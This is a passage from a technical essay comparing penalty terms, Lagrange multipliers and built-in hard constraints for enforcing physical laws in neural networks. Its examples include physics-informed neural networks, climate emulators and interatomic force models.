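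On 1,172 prompts, human judges found their model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. But they had also replaced the cost model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The new cost model may well have mattered more, because a multiplier enforces whatever the cost model measures, including its mistakes. When experts checked 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, they confirmed at least 714 as safe, while Safe RLHF's own cost model had marked only 94 as safe.

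### The case for keeping a fixed penalty

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to requirements that must be met. They accept that a penalty is the better tool for a preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold. Much scientific knowledge is of this kind. A law that holds only approximately has no obvious limit to enforce, and enforcing a wrong law exactly would make the model wrong. The Bayesian reading of λ as noise relative to the size of expected violations therefore fits an approximate law better than a hard limit does.

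A penalty is also simple to use, since it needs only one loss, a standard optimiser and no extra variables, and a little tuning is often enough. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan, for example, found workable weights for their porosity bounds by testing on held-out data. The Lagrangian method is nearly as convenient, but it can oscillate, and its multiplier is noisy because networks compute their constraints on small random batches of data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a fixed penalty faces the same noise and the same irregular loss, and that the builder still has to deal with the difficulty when choosing the weight. Their argument is convincing when there is a definite limit to meet. It is less convincing when the only goal is lower error on new data, because then no particular level of violation is correct and held-out error tests the weight directly.

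Their argument about accountability is harder to answer. An outsider can check a stated limit, such as a maximum error in the mass balance, and anyone who relaxes it has to change the number openly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A multiplier that never stops growing is also a useful warning, because it often means that the model cannot meet the constraint.

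Neither approach ensures that a requirement holds on new inputs. Lanzillotta and colleagues note that their method enforces a constraint on each training example but guarantees nothing about other examples. Physical penalties have an advantage here because a developer can check the residual at unlabelled points not used in training and add constraints where it is large.

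## Why added physics terms can make a network harder to train

Training with a penalty can fail in two ways. The loss may be lowest at a wrong model, for example because λ is badly chosen or the collocation points are too sparse. Or training may never reach the right model, even though that model has a lower loss. Comparing the trained network's loss with that of a model known to be good shows which problem occurred.

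Chen, Howard and Stinis (2025), in *Self-adaptive weighting and sampling for physics-informed neural networks*, found a wrong minimum much like that of the cooling drink whose curve drops between collocation points. They trained a PINN to solve −ε²u″ + u = 1 on an interval of length 1, with u = 0 at both ends and ε = 0.0001. The solution is almost exactly 1 except in a layer roughly 0.0001 wide at each end, where it drops to zero. Their 128 evenly spaced collocation points were about 0.008 apart and missed these layers, so the PINN reached residuals below 10⁻¹⁰ with a wrong solution. A better optimiser would not have helped, because the loss was already practically zero. When the loss stays high, the problem lies in the training itself.

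### The convection equation

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that PINNs failed on equations simple enough to solve by hand. One was the convection equation, which describes something that moves at a constant speed β without changing shape:

du/dt + β du/dx = 0

The wave starts as sin x on a region of length 2π whose right edge connects to its left edge. The exact solution is sin(x − βt), where β is the wave's speed. At β = 30, the wave crosses the region almost five times in one unit of time.

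Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained a network of four 50-neuron layers with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. They tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2 and averaged the results over at least ten runs. The relative error was 0.750 at β = 20, 0.897 at β = 30 and 0.961 at β = 40. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1, so the network at β = 30 was hardly better, and it matched the wave only at early times.

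To see why, they plotted the loss around the trained network as a surface, moving the parameters small distances along the two directions in which the loss curves most sharply. At β = 1 the surface was smooth. At larger β it was rugged and lopsided, and training had stopped at a point where the loss was still very high. The plot covers only two of thousands of directions, and only near the point where training ended, so it can't show what happened earlier in training.

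Changing λ did not solve the problem. Raising it lowered the error slightly but made the loss surface more rugged, and the error stayed high at every weight tested.

A formula with two parameters gives some intuition for this. Let u = a·sin(x − ct), a wave of height a that moves at speed c. The average squared misfit to the starting values is (a − 1)²/2, and the average squared residual is a²(β − c)²/2. With λ = 1, the best height for a given speed is a = 1/(1 + (β − c)²), and the loss at that height is

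½ × (β − c)² / (1 + (β − c)²)

For β = 30, the loss at the best height is 0.499 at c = 0, 0.495 at c = 20, 0.25 at c = 29 and 0 at c = 30. The minimum is the correct answer, but it sits in a narrow dip, and the loss is almost flat elsewhere. At c = 0 the slope is about 6,800 times smaller than at c = 29, and the best height is 1/901, so the solution is nearly zero. Lowering λ to 0.001 widens the dip and makes the slope at c = 0 over 200 times larger. That would help in this formula because the minimum stays in the same place. But a real network is more flexible, and with a small λ it can fit the starting values without satisfying the equation well elsewhere.

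### Raising the difficulty gradually

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to train at β = 1 and then raise β in steps of 1. The speed c then stays within about one unit of its target, where the slope is steep. Krishnapriyan and colleagues did this with the network and called it curriculum regularisation. They trained the network at a low β, used the resulting parameters as the starting point for a higher β, and continued up to the target β.

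The relative error fell from 0.750 to 0.0098 at β = 20, from 0.897 to 0.0202 at β = 30, and from 0.961 to 0.0533 at β = 40. The network and the final loss were the same as before, so the failure did not come from a network too small to represent the solution.

This doesn't prove that the optimiser was the only cause. Andersen and Matsubara blame overfitting for some well-known PINN failures, and a good starting point would also help in that case, by keeping the network away from a wrong solution that satisfies the equation at the collocation points. The high final loss in the plots is evidence that poor optimisation caused the failures in these runs. Other versions of the same equation, with different optimisers and numbers of points, could still fail because of overfitting.

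Krishnapriyan and colleagues also tried dividing the time span into short segments. The network learns the solution over the first segment, its prediction at the end becomes the starting state for the next one, and so on. Conventional numerical solvers advance through time in a similar way. They tested this on a reaction-diffusion equation,

du/dt = ν d²u/dx² + ρu(1 − u)

in which a substance spreads at a rate set by ν and grows towards 1 at a rate set by ρ. With ν = 5 and ρ = 5, the relative error fell from 0.935 to 0.024, with the same total number of collocation points. The method worked less well for convection. With β = 30, ten segments reduced the error from 0.738 to 0.105, and twenty segments only to 0.213. (The starting figure differs from 0.897 because this comparison used more collocation points.) Errors at the end of one segment carry over into the next, which may explain why the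 shorter segments did worse.

### Derivatives and ill-conditioning

A loss is ill-conditioned when it is much steeper in some directions than in others, and derivatives in a penalty term cause this. Suppose a network's prediction contains a small error 0.01·sin(kx). The squared error in the values is the same for every k, but the second derivative of the error has size 0.01k², so its square grows as k⁴. If the penalty contains a second derivative, an error with k = 10 therefore adds 10,000 times as much to it as one with k = 1. As with a large λ, gradient descent then needs small steps, so it corrects smooth errors very slowly.

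Ridge regression has the opposite effect, because it adds the same curvature in every direction. Krishnapriyan and colleagues stress this difference between a physics penalty and an ordinary regulariser. For a grid of N points, they estimate that the condition number, roughly the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, grows like (βN)² for convection and (νN²)² for diffusion. With N = 100, that is about 9 million for convection at β = 30 and 100 million for diffusion at ν = 1. The estimates are rough, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues note that other factors also matter. For example, a strongly diffusing substance soon becomes uniform, and a uniform solution is easy to learn.

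In *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*, Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020) measured the curvature of each loss term for a Helmholtz equation whose solution oscillates four times as fast in one direction as in the other. Many curvatures of the residual term were very large, up to about 100,000, while those of the boundary term stayed small. With a curvature of 100,000, plain gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below 0.00002. During training the boundary term fell steadily, but the residual term oscillated wildly, even though every step used all the points.

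### Gradients of different sizes

Derivatives also make the gradients of the terms differ in size. If an equation's solution is sin(Cx) and the amplitude of the network's wave is 1% too large, the boundary values are wrong by at most 0.01, but the second derivative is wrong by up to 0.01C². The squared residual can therefore be C⁴ times the squared boundary error, or 10,000 times for C = 10. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris derived the same C⁴ scaling for an upper bound on the residual term's gradient. In their experiments, training followed the larger gradient, and the networks reached a small residual with the wrong boundary values.

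Their remedy sets the weights from the gradients during training. The residual keeps a weight of 1, and each data-fit term gets its own weight, which the program updates every few steps:

1. Divide the largest entry of the residual's gradient by the average size of the entries in the data-fit term's gradient.
2. Set the new weight to 10% of the old weight plus 90% of this ratio.

If the largest entry is 5 and the average is 0.01, the ratio is 500 and the weight rises from 1 to about 450. Apart from its effect on the step size, this is the same as lowering λ to about 1/450.

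The paper reports tests of adaptive weights on the Helmholtz equation, with nine network sizes and ten runs for each. An ordinary physics-informed neural network had errors between 8% and 31%. The adaptive weights reduced them to between 0.5% and 5.4%, an improvement of 5 to 27 times depending on the network. The paper's headline improvement of 50 to 100 times comes from combining the weights with a new network architecture that multiplies features of the inputs together. On the Klein-Gordon equation, which describes a type of wave, the weights alone reduced the error from 17.9% to 1.06% with no measurable increase in training time. Adding the new architecture reduced it to 0.28%, but training took five times as long.

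Adaptive weights can also fail. Singh, Kamble and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilized Adaptive Loss and Residual-Based Collocation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, gave each term a weight that falls as its gradient grows. On Burgers' equation, the boundary errors fell about tenfold, but the error of the whole solution only fell from 48.7% to 48.2%. Moving collocation points to places with large residuals and training for 2,000 more passes reduced it to 27.2%. On the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes boundaries between two phases of a material, the weight of the residual rose to about 0.99 and the boundary errors grew five to seven times, even though a minimum weight of 0.05 was meant to protect the other terms.

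Other ordinary PINNs solve versions of the Burgers equation with errors below 1%, so something specific to this experiment, such as its short training or its reference solution, probably accounts for much of the 48%.

Weights can't help much where there are no collocation points. On the problem with thin layers, Chen and colleagues gave each point its own weight, larger where the residual was falling slowly, but this did little by itself. Replacing a fifth of the points every 100 steps, favoring places with large residuals, helped much more. Together, the two methods reached an error of 0.01% with 2,048 points, compared with about 12.6% for an ordinary PINN with 10,000, and added less than 20% to the training time.

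Another approach is to let training choose the weights. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed learned uncertainty weights in 2018 for networks that do several image tasks at once. Each term L gets a trainable number s, and the loss contains

e^(−s) × L + s

In the Bayesian interpretation, s is the logarithm of a noise variance. The expression is smallest when e^(−s) = 1/L, so each term's weight becomes one divided by its size. A term that has fallen to 0.0001 gets a weight of 10,000. This can be harmful in a PINN, because the residual is often the easiest term to make small, and the rule then gives it even more weight.

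### Gradients that point in opposing directions

Even gradients of similar size can work against each other. Suppose a model has two parameters, the data-fit term has gradient (3, 1) and the penalty has gradient (−2, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is

(3 × (−2) + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √5) = −0.71

When the cosine is negative, a small step in the direction that lowers one term fastest raises the other. The sum of the gradients here is (1, 2). A small step against this sum lowers the data-fit term but does not change the penalty, because (1, 2) is at right angles to the penalty's gradient, (−2, 1). If the penalty's gradient were ten times longer, the sum would be (−17, 11), and the step would worsen the fit to the data.

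Conflict-removing updates change the gradients before adding them. The best-known version is PCGrad. When two gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative cosine, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − ((g₁ · g₂) / (g₂ · g₂)) × g₂

and does the same for g₂. This removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. In the example, (3, 1) becomes (1, 2) and (−2, 1) becomes (−0.5, 1.5). Their sum is (0.5, 3.5), and a small step against it lowers both terms.

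The new sum equals 1.5 times the original data-fit gradient plus 2 times the original penalty gradient. So conflict removal reweights the two terms, and the program recalculates the weights at every step from the angle between the gradients.

Projection doesn't settle how to trade the data off against the law. In the earlier example with a single number u, a measurement of 2 and a law requiring 1, the two gradients point in opposite directions for every u between 1 and 2. Projection reduces both to zero, so training stops as soon as u enters this range. The final u is near 2 if it started above the range and near 1 if it started below. The position on the Pareto front therefore depends on the starting parameters rather than on the builder's choice.

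In *Architecture—Optimization Co-Design for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Niu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested PCGrad on seven problems, with five runs each. The average error fell from 9.2% to 0.67% on the Helmholtz problem whose solution oscillates faster in one direction, and from 2.8% to 0.51% on Klein-Gordon. On Burgers' equation it went from 0.32% to 0.29%, well within the variation between runs, while a change of architecture reduced the error to 0.07%.

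*Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Kim and N'guessan, 2026) compares 16 training methods on five equations. The paper's own method adds a small block to each layer for every term in the loss, and a penalty that encourages the blocks to work in different directions. All the blocks contribute to a single output, so every term still acts on the same solution. The table shows average errors in percent. FAMO and GradNorm are adaptive weighting methods that use the values of the terms and the sizes of their gradients, respectively.

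| Method | Burgers | Helmholtz | Allen-Cahn | Convection-diffusion | Klein-Gordon | Average rank of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PINN | 0.84 | 2.8 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Learned uncertainty weights | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 48.9 | 9.3 |
| GradNorm | 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| FAMO | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 6.4 |
| PCGrad | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.90 | 6.0 |
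| Adapters | 0.49 | 1.5 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Adapters and FAMO | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.16 | 4.4 |

Most entries average five runs, but the PCGrad figure for Allen-Cahn comes from one.

Learned uncertainty weights ranked below the ordinary PINN. GradNorm was excellent on Helmholtz but made results worse on the other four equations. Adapters with FAMO had the best average rank, but most of the large gains came from FAMO. On Klein-Gordon, the combination improved on the ordinary PINN by a factor of 29, while FAMO alone improved on it by a factor of 18 and adapters alone hardly improved on it at all. No method gained much on Allen-Cahn and convection-diffusion, where the ordinary PINN was already accurate.

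Causal training, which gives weight to later times only once the residuals at earlier times are small, was also unreliable. Its error on the Klein-Gordon equation was 98%, about as bad as predicting zero.

On inverse problems, where the network also had to estimate a physical constant, PCGrad and three similar conflict-removing methods broke down within 50 to 200 steps. The gradients for the network's parameters and for the constant differed in size by a factor of about 10,000. Reweighting remained stable, and FAMO reduced the error from 27% to 0.23% on an inverse version of Poisson's equation. Adapters gave no further improvement on that problem, but they helped considerably on an inverse heat problem with four loss terms.

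Kim and N'guessan recommend diagnosing the problem before choosing a remedy. They train an ordinary PINN for 1,000 steps and record how often pairs of gradients conflict. If fewer than 5% of pairs conflict, or if the conflict soon fades, they use FAMO alone. If it persists, they add adapters, which increase training time by about 30%. The advice is sensible, but the thresholds come from the same group of benchmarks on which they report the gains.

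### Second-order optimisers

Reweighting changes the relative sizes of the terms but leaves the ill-conditioning within each term. Second-order optimisers address this by using the curvature of the loss. For the loss x² + 100y², the curvatures are 2 and 200, and dividing each slope by its curvature gives the exact step to the minimum. A network's parameters interact, so the optimiser needs a matrix of curvatures. The Gauss-Newton method approximates this matrix from the first derivatives of the residuals, which works because the loss is a sum of squares.

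The matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 10,000 parameters needs 100 million entries, which fit on one graphics card. The matrix is too large for networks with billions of parameters, but PINNs are often small enough to use the method.

*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) uses PINNs to look for solutions of fluid equations that start smooth and develop infinite gradients in finite time. Some of these singularities are unstable, meaning that the slightest change to the starting state prevents them from forming. A simulation that advances through time amplifies its own rounding errors and drifts away from such a solution. The paper uses coordinates that zoom in as the singularity forms, which turns the growing spike into a fixed shape. A PINN can then solve for the whole shape at once, without simulating its growth.

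Adam followed by L-BFGS, the usual choice for PINNs, gave solutions that were too inaccurate. Gauss-Newton reached a maximum residual of about 10⁻⁸ within 50,000 steps, or about three hours on one graphics card. For some solutions, the researchers then trained a second network to learn the small error left by the first. This second problem is easier because the equation for a small error is almost linear. For two solutions of a simplified one-dimensional model, the maximum residual fell to about 10⁻¹³, close to the rounding error of the hardware. They cite an error of about 10⁻³ as typical of earlier PINNs.

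Besides the optimiser, the method used a network with the solution's symmetries and its decay at large distances built in. The loss penalised the derivatives of the residual as well as the residual itself, because otherwise the network could produce a spiky solution that was accurate only near the collocation points. A separate term fixed the solution's value at one point, which excluded the zero solution.

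The residual was not the only check on the results. For example, the theory predicts how many kinds of disturbance should destroy each singularity, and the count matched for every confirmed unstable solution. A candidate for a fourth unstable solution of the Boussinesq equations, which describe flows driven by differences in density, was not accurate enough to meet the standard for confirmation. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the most unstable solutions had remained at residuals of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. Normalising the gradients brought such solutions close to machine precision and made it possible to confirm a fourth unstable solution for flow through porous material.

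So poor accuracy is not an inherent limit of PINNs. But these results came from small networks that specialists adapted to one family of equations over many rounds of experiments. Wang, Bennani and colleagues say they do not offer PINNs as general-purpose solvers, and they claim no speed advantage.

### Switching a penalty on late

When a network has plenty of data, the builder can leave out the penalty at first and add it once the predictions are roughly right. A well-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues described it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

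A protein is a chain of amino acids. AlphaFold 2 treats each one as a rigid piece that it can move and rotate freely, so nothing in this part of the design forces neighbouring pieces to stay connected. A structural violation loss penalises wrong bond lengths between neighbours, wrong bond angles, and overlapping atoms. Each part of the loss is a hinge that is zero when the error is within a tolerance.

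According to the supplement, the violation loss had a weight of 0 during initial training, which used about 10 million samples, and a weight of 1 during a shorter fine-tuning stage. The main term for the accuracy of the structure had a weight of 0.5. The reason given for the delay is that using the violation loss early made training highly unstable. This fits the design, because early on the network needs to move pieces long distances, often through one another, and a penalty on every broken bond or overlap would resist those moves. However, the supplement gives no comparison of runs, and fine-tuning also changed other settings, including the length of the protein segments and the learning rate. The example therefore supports delaying the loss but does not measure how much the timing contributed.

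The remaining violations were usually small, and a separate energy calculation after prediction could remove them.

The same schedule would not work for a PINN that has only initial and boundary values, because without the residual it has no information about the interior. Raising β gradually is the closer equivalent there, because the penalty is present from the start and only its difficulty changes.

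## Building the constraint into the model instead

A hard constraint makes the model satisfy the law for every input, including those between collocation points, from the first training step. The law then needs no term in the loss, so there is no weight to choose and no conflict between its gradient and those of the other terms. A Lagrange multiplier also removes the need to choose a weight, but it only reduces violations at the points used in training. To impose a hard constraint, the builder has to find a formula for the model that satisfies the law for all parameter values.

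### Trial functions

Lagaris and colleagues' formula A + x × N(x), which fixes a starting value, is one of a family. If the solution must equal A at x = 0 and B at x = 1, Lagaris and colleagues use

u(x) = A(1 − x) + Bx + x(1 − x) × N(x)

For a rod whose ends stay at 20 °C and 80 °C, the temperature can be written as T(x) = 20(1 − x) + 80x + x(1 − x)N(x), where x runs from 0 to 1 along the rod and N(x) is the network's output. The first two terms draw a straight line between the two known temperatures, and the factor x(1 − x) is zero at both ends. In the middle, the formula gives 50 + 0.25 × N(0.5), so the network can set any temperature there, but it cannot change the temperature at the ends. On a square plate, the factor becomes x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is zero along all four edges.

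Building the boundary values into the model removes the boundary term from the loss, so adaptive weights are no longer needed to keep the residual's gradient from overwhelming that term's gradient.

The formulas get clumsier as the conditions do. Suppose the plate's slope, rather than its value, is known along the edge y = 1. The part that contains the network becomes

x(1 − x)y × [N(x, y) − N(x, 1) − ∂N/∂y(x, 1)]

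so every evaluation inside the plate also needs the network's value and slope at the edge. An irregular region needs a function that is zero along the whole boundary and nowhere inside, which can be hard to write down.

### Closure and projection

A conservation law links several outputs, so a model can predict all but one of them and compute the last. For the reservoir, the network predicts inflow and outflow, and the model sets

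change in store = inflow − outflow

Computing one term of the budget from the others makes the budget balance for any parameter values, but the computed term then combines the errors of the others. If the predicted inflow is 3 cubic metres a second too high and the predicted outflow is 1 too high, the computed change in storage is 2 too high.

Projection spreads the correction out. The network predicts every quantity, and a final step moves the prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the law. For a law of the form c · y = 0, where y lists the predictions and c their coefficients, the formula is

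y − c × (c · y)/(c · c)

Suppose the network predicts an inflow of 52, an outflow of 30 and a change in storage of 20. The coefficients are (1, −1, −1), the budget is off by 2, and c · c is 3. Projection therefore shifts each quantity by two thirds, to 51⅓, 30⅔ and 20⅔. If the true values satisfy the law, this step cannot increase the total squared error, although it can make an individual prediction less accurate.

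Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an especially simple case in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*. Their network predicted the rate of change at 101 points of a heat equation, and the projection subtracted the average rate from each prediction to keep the total constant.

### Output layers for bounds and rules

Inequalities on single outputs are easy to build into a model. The output e^z is positive for every z, and m/(1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0 and m, which would suit the porosity of a printed part.

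Some logical rules are nearly as easy. Most classifiers already end in a softmax layer, which turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The outputs of a softmax layer always add up to 1, so the layer encodes the rule that exactly one class is correct. For "every raven is black", the network can output the probability of "black" and the probability of "raven" given "black", then multiply the two to get the probability of "raven", which can therefore never exceed the probability of "black".

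A model can enforce a general logical rule by discarding the forbidden combinations of outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. In the exactly-one example with outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three permitted combinations had a total probability of 0.582. Dividing their probabilities by this total gives 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04, and every forbidden combination gets zero. The negative logarithm of the same total is the semantic loss, so both methods need the same compiled circuit, and neither is practical when the rule is too hard to compile.

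### Soft and hard enforcement in a climate model

The clearest direct comparison is in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019). Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to resolve individual clouds. The researchers trained a network to predict how clouds and small-scale air currents heat and moisten each column at 30 heights, along with rain and radiation. The outputs had to conserve energy, water and two kinds of radiation.

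One version of the network had no constraint, and a second added the squared violation of the laws to the loss. A third predicted all but four of the outputs and computed those four from the laws inside the network, so training still compared all the outputs with data. All three trained on 42 million samples from a simulated ocean-covered planet. The table gives average results on held-out samples, in W²/m⁴.

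| Version | Squared error | Squared violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network, no constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Network, penalty with 1% of the weight | 151 | 38 |
| Network, penalty with 99% of the weight | about 380 | 3 |
| Network, laws built in | 152 | 0.00000000085 |

The unconstrained network was about twice as accurate as linear regression but violated the laws more. Its typical violation, the square root of 90, was about 9.5 watts per square metre. Beucler and colleagues warn that over a long simulation this spurious energy could exceed the warming effect of greenhouse gases. As the penalty reduced the violations, it also made the network less and less accurate. Building the laws into the network eliminated the violations and increased squared error by 2%.

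The constraint did not make the network more accurate overall, though. It reduced the error of the combined heating term in the energy law but not of that term's individual parts, and it did not improve the rain predictions. According to Beucler and colleagues, obeying conservation laws also does not guarantee good predictions in a warmer climate.

The computed outputs also had larger errors than the same outputs in other networks. Giving them more weight in the data-fit term removed this bias, but large weights raised the total error. Computing these outputs only after training, a common shortcut, was worse. In one pair of networks, the squared error at one computed height was 44 with the laws inside the network and 240 with the laws added after training.

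### Newer climate emulators

Newer emulators replace the whole atmospheric model. They predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, feed the prediction back in, and repeat this for simulated years, so small errors in the amount of air or water can add up. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, corrects each predicted state so that the budgets of dry air and water balance and rainfall is never negative.

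Zhang and colleagues briefly retrained ACE2 with and without these corrections. Over forecasts from October 1940, the mass of dry air, measured as surface pressure, drifted by up to 0.06 pascals with the corrections. Without them, it drifted by up to 1,332 pascals, more than 1% of the atmosphere's mass. The model predicted negative rain in 33% of cases without the corrections and never with them.

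The gains in accuracy were much smaller. At 24 hours, the corrections cut the error by 1% for temperature and 2.6% for rain. Over 10 and 30 days, they raised the error for rain by about 2%. Weather at a given place is hardly predictable that far ahead, so this increase is weak evidence about the simulated climate. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025), an earlier test in a different weather model, reports that the benefit grew with forecast length because the original model gradually lost moisture and energy.

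A correction can also hide a deteriorating network. In *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026) fine-tuned an emulator whose last step multiplied the rain everywhere by one factor, chosen to close the global water budget. If the network predicts a total of 10 units and the budget requires 12, the factor is 1.2. If the predicted total drops to 5 units with the same pattern, the factor becomes 2.4 and the corrected rain is unchanged. The loss compared only the corrected rain with the data, so it did not penalize the network for predicting the wrong total.

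Over 18 passes through the data, the correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1% and the uncorrected rain ended up about 20% too low, although the budget closed to machine precision at every step. Chapman and colleagues then made two changes. They compared the uncorrected rain with the data, and they added a soft penalty equal to the squared difference between the correction factor and 1. They kept the exact correction for the final output. Within one further pass, the correction fell below 1%. In a separate test with four short runs, either change alone prevented the drift.

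Zhang and colleagues found a related dependence in ACE2. With the corrections switched off, networks trained with them made 60% larger errors for rain at 24 hours than networks trained without them, but smaller errors at 10 and 30 days. These figures come from three training runs. In an experiment with nine runs, adding a small term for the uncorrected rain turned a 4.9% disadvantage at 72 hours into a 4.4% advantage and slightly improved the corrected 24-hour forecasts.

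### Forces as the gradient of an energy

To simulate a molecule or a crystal, a program needs the force on every atom at every time step. Quantum-mechanical calculations supply accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train networks on their results. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy V falls as the atom moves:

f = −∂V/∂r

A network can predict the energy of a group of atoms, and automatic differentiation then gives the forces. These forces are conservative, meaning that they do no net work on atoms that return to where they started. Predicting the forces directly is faster, but the predicted forces may not correspond to any energy function.

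For example, the force f = (−y, x) in a plane has no matching energy. It pushes a particle around the origin, and the particle gains 2π units of energy on every lap of a circle of radius 1. If a force is the gradient of an energy, its x-component must change with y at the same rate as its y-component changes with x. Here the rates are −1 and 1.

*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) used this test to measure how far real models are from being conservative, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained a network to predict the forces in liquid water directly, and it scored 0.004. Orb-v2, a general-purpose model that also predicts forces directly, scored 0.015.

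These small departures ruined a simulation in which the total energy should stay constant. The water heated up at about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Orb-v2, which had not been trained on this water data, heated it about ten times faster. The same architecture with forces computed from an energy kept the temperature near its starting value.

Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that holds the temperature fixed by adjusting the atoms' velocities. Bigi and colleagues found that a thermostat can absorb the extra heat, but only with side effects. A gentle thermostat acting on each atom left the water 13 degrees too hot. One strong enough to fix this made the molecules diffuse about five times more slowly, so the simulation had to run longer and lost the speed advantage of direct forces. A thermostat acting only on the total kinetic energy kept the average temperature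 right but left the oxygen atoms 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold. With Orb-v2, the oxygen was 70 degrees too cold and the hydrogen 36 degrees too hot.

Penalizing asymmetry in the Jacobian of the predicted forces is possible in principle, but for N atoms it needs about 3N evaluations of the network, or 3,000 for a system of 1,000 atoms. Computing the forces as the negative gradient of a predicted energy guarantees a symmetric Jacobian and takes two to three times as much computation as predicting the forces directly.

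### Why some developers accept direct forces

A simulation may need millions of steps, so a factor of two or three in speed matters. In *Orb-v3*, Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025) released their models in direct and conservative versions. For 1,000 atoms, the direct version ran 125 steps per second and the conservative one 28. At one femtosecond per step, simulating a nanosecond takes about 2.2 hours with the direct version and 10 hours with the conservative one. Limiting each atom to 20 neighbours raised the speeds to 217 and 41 steps per second. Rhodes and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the task, and report that their direct models predicted vibrations and heat capacities about as well as other leading models.

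An independent comparison supports part of this. In *MatCalc*, Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested a direct and a conservative Orb-v3 model that differ only in how they obtain the forces. Their errors were nearly identical for formation energies and heat capacities. For stiffness under compression, the direct model's error was 48 GPa and the conservative model's was 15 GPa, a wider gap than the 12 and 8 GPa that Rhodes and colleagues had reported for a larger set of materials. For the logarithm of thermal conductivity, the direct model's error was 0.36 and the conservative model's was 0.06. In a simulation of silicon, the direct model's total energy rose by 4.5 meV per atom per picosecond, enough to warm the crystal by roughly 17 degrees each picosecond, while the conservative model's energy drifted by less than 0.0001 meV per atom per picosecond.

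Ordinary test errors can miss the problem. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, trained the same network both ways on inorganic crystals. The force errors were almost equal, at 43.6 and 44.0 meV/Å, but only the conservative version kept the energy steady in simulations. Direct models also do worse on unfamiliar structures. *MLIP Arena* (2025) reports that their energy errors grew as simulated structures became less like the training data, and that simulations drifted towards such structures over time.

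Several groups now use direct forces only to speed up training or simulation. Fu and colleagues first trained a network to predict forces directly, then replaced its force output with the gradient of an energy and continued training. This cut the training time by 40% and gave a lower validation loss than training the conservative version from scratch. Bigi and colleagues ran simulations with direct forces at every step and a correction from conservative forces every eighth step. The results were practically indistinguishable from a fully conservative simulation, and the run took only about 20% longer than one with direct forces alone. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops the same idea with a small direct model trained to reproduce the output of a larger conservative one.

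### Orb-v3 and equigrad

The conservative versions of Orb-v3 build in one physical constraint and use a penalty for another. They compute forces as the exact negative gradient of the predicted energy. The energy of a group of atoms should also stay the same when the whole group rotates. A training penalty called equigrad encourages this, but the network's operations are not restricted to ones that guarantee it.

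The penalty starts from a rotation that does nothing and measures how fast the predicted energy would change if the rotation grew:

R = e^(G − Gᵀ), Δ = ∂E(rᵀR, hR)/∂G at G = 0

Here r holds the positions of the atoms, h describes the repeating cell of the crystal, and G is a 3-by-3 matrix of zeros. Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped, and e to the power of any matrix of the form G − Gᵀ is a rotation. Because G is zero, the rotation R leaves everything in place and does not change the prediction. The penalty is the squared size of Δ, which is zero for a model whose energy does not change under rotation.

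In a two-dimensional version with one atom at (x, y), a model might predict E = x² + 1.1y². Rotating the atom about the origin changes this energy at a rate of 0.2xy per radian. At (1, 1) the rate is 0.2 and the penalty, its square, is 0.04, so gradient descent moves the two coefficients, 1 and 1.1, towards each other. At (1, 0) the rate is zero although the model is still wrong, so the penalty needs examples in many orientations, just as a PINN needs many collocation points.

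Equigrad adds almost no computation in a conservative model, because training already differentiates the energy with respect to the positions. In tests by Rhodes and colleagues on 103 crystals, equigrad reduced the variation in predicted energy over random rotations about fivefold.

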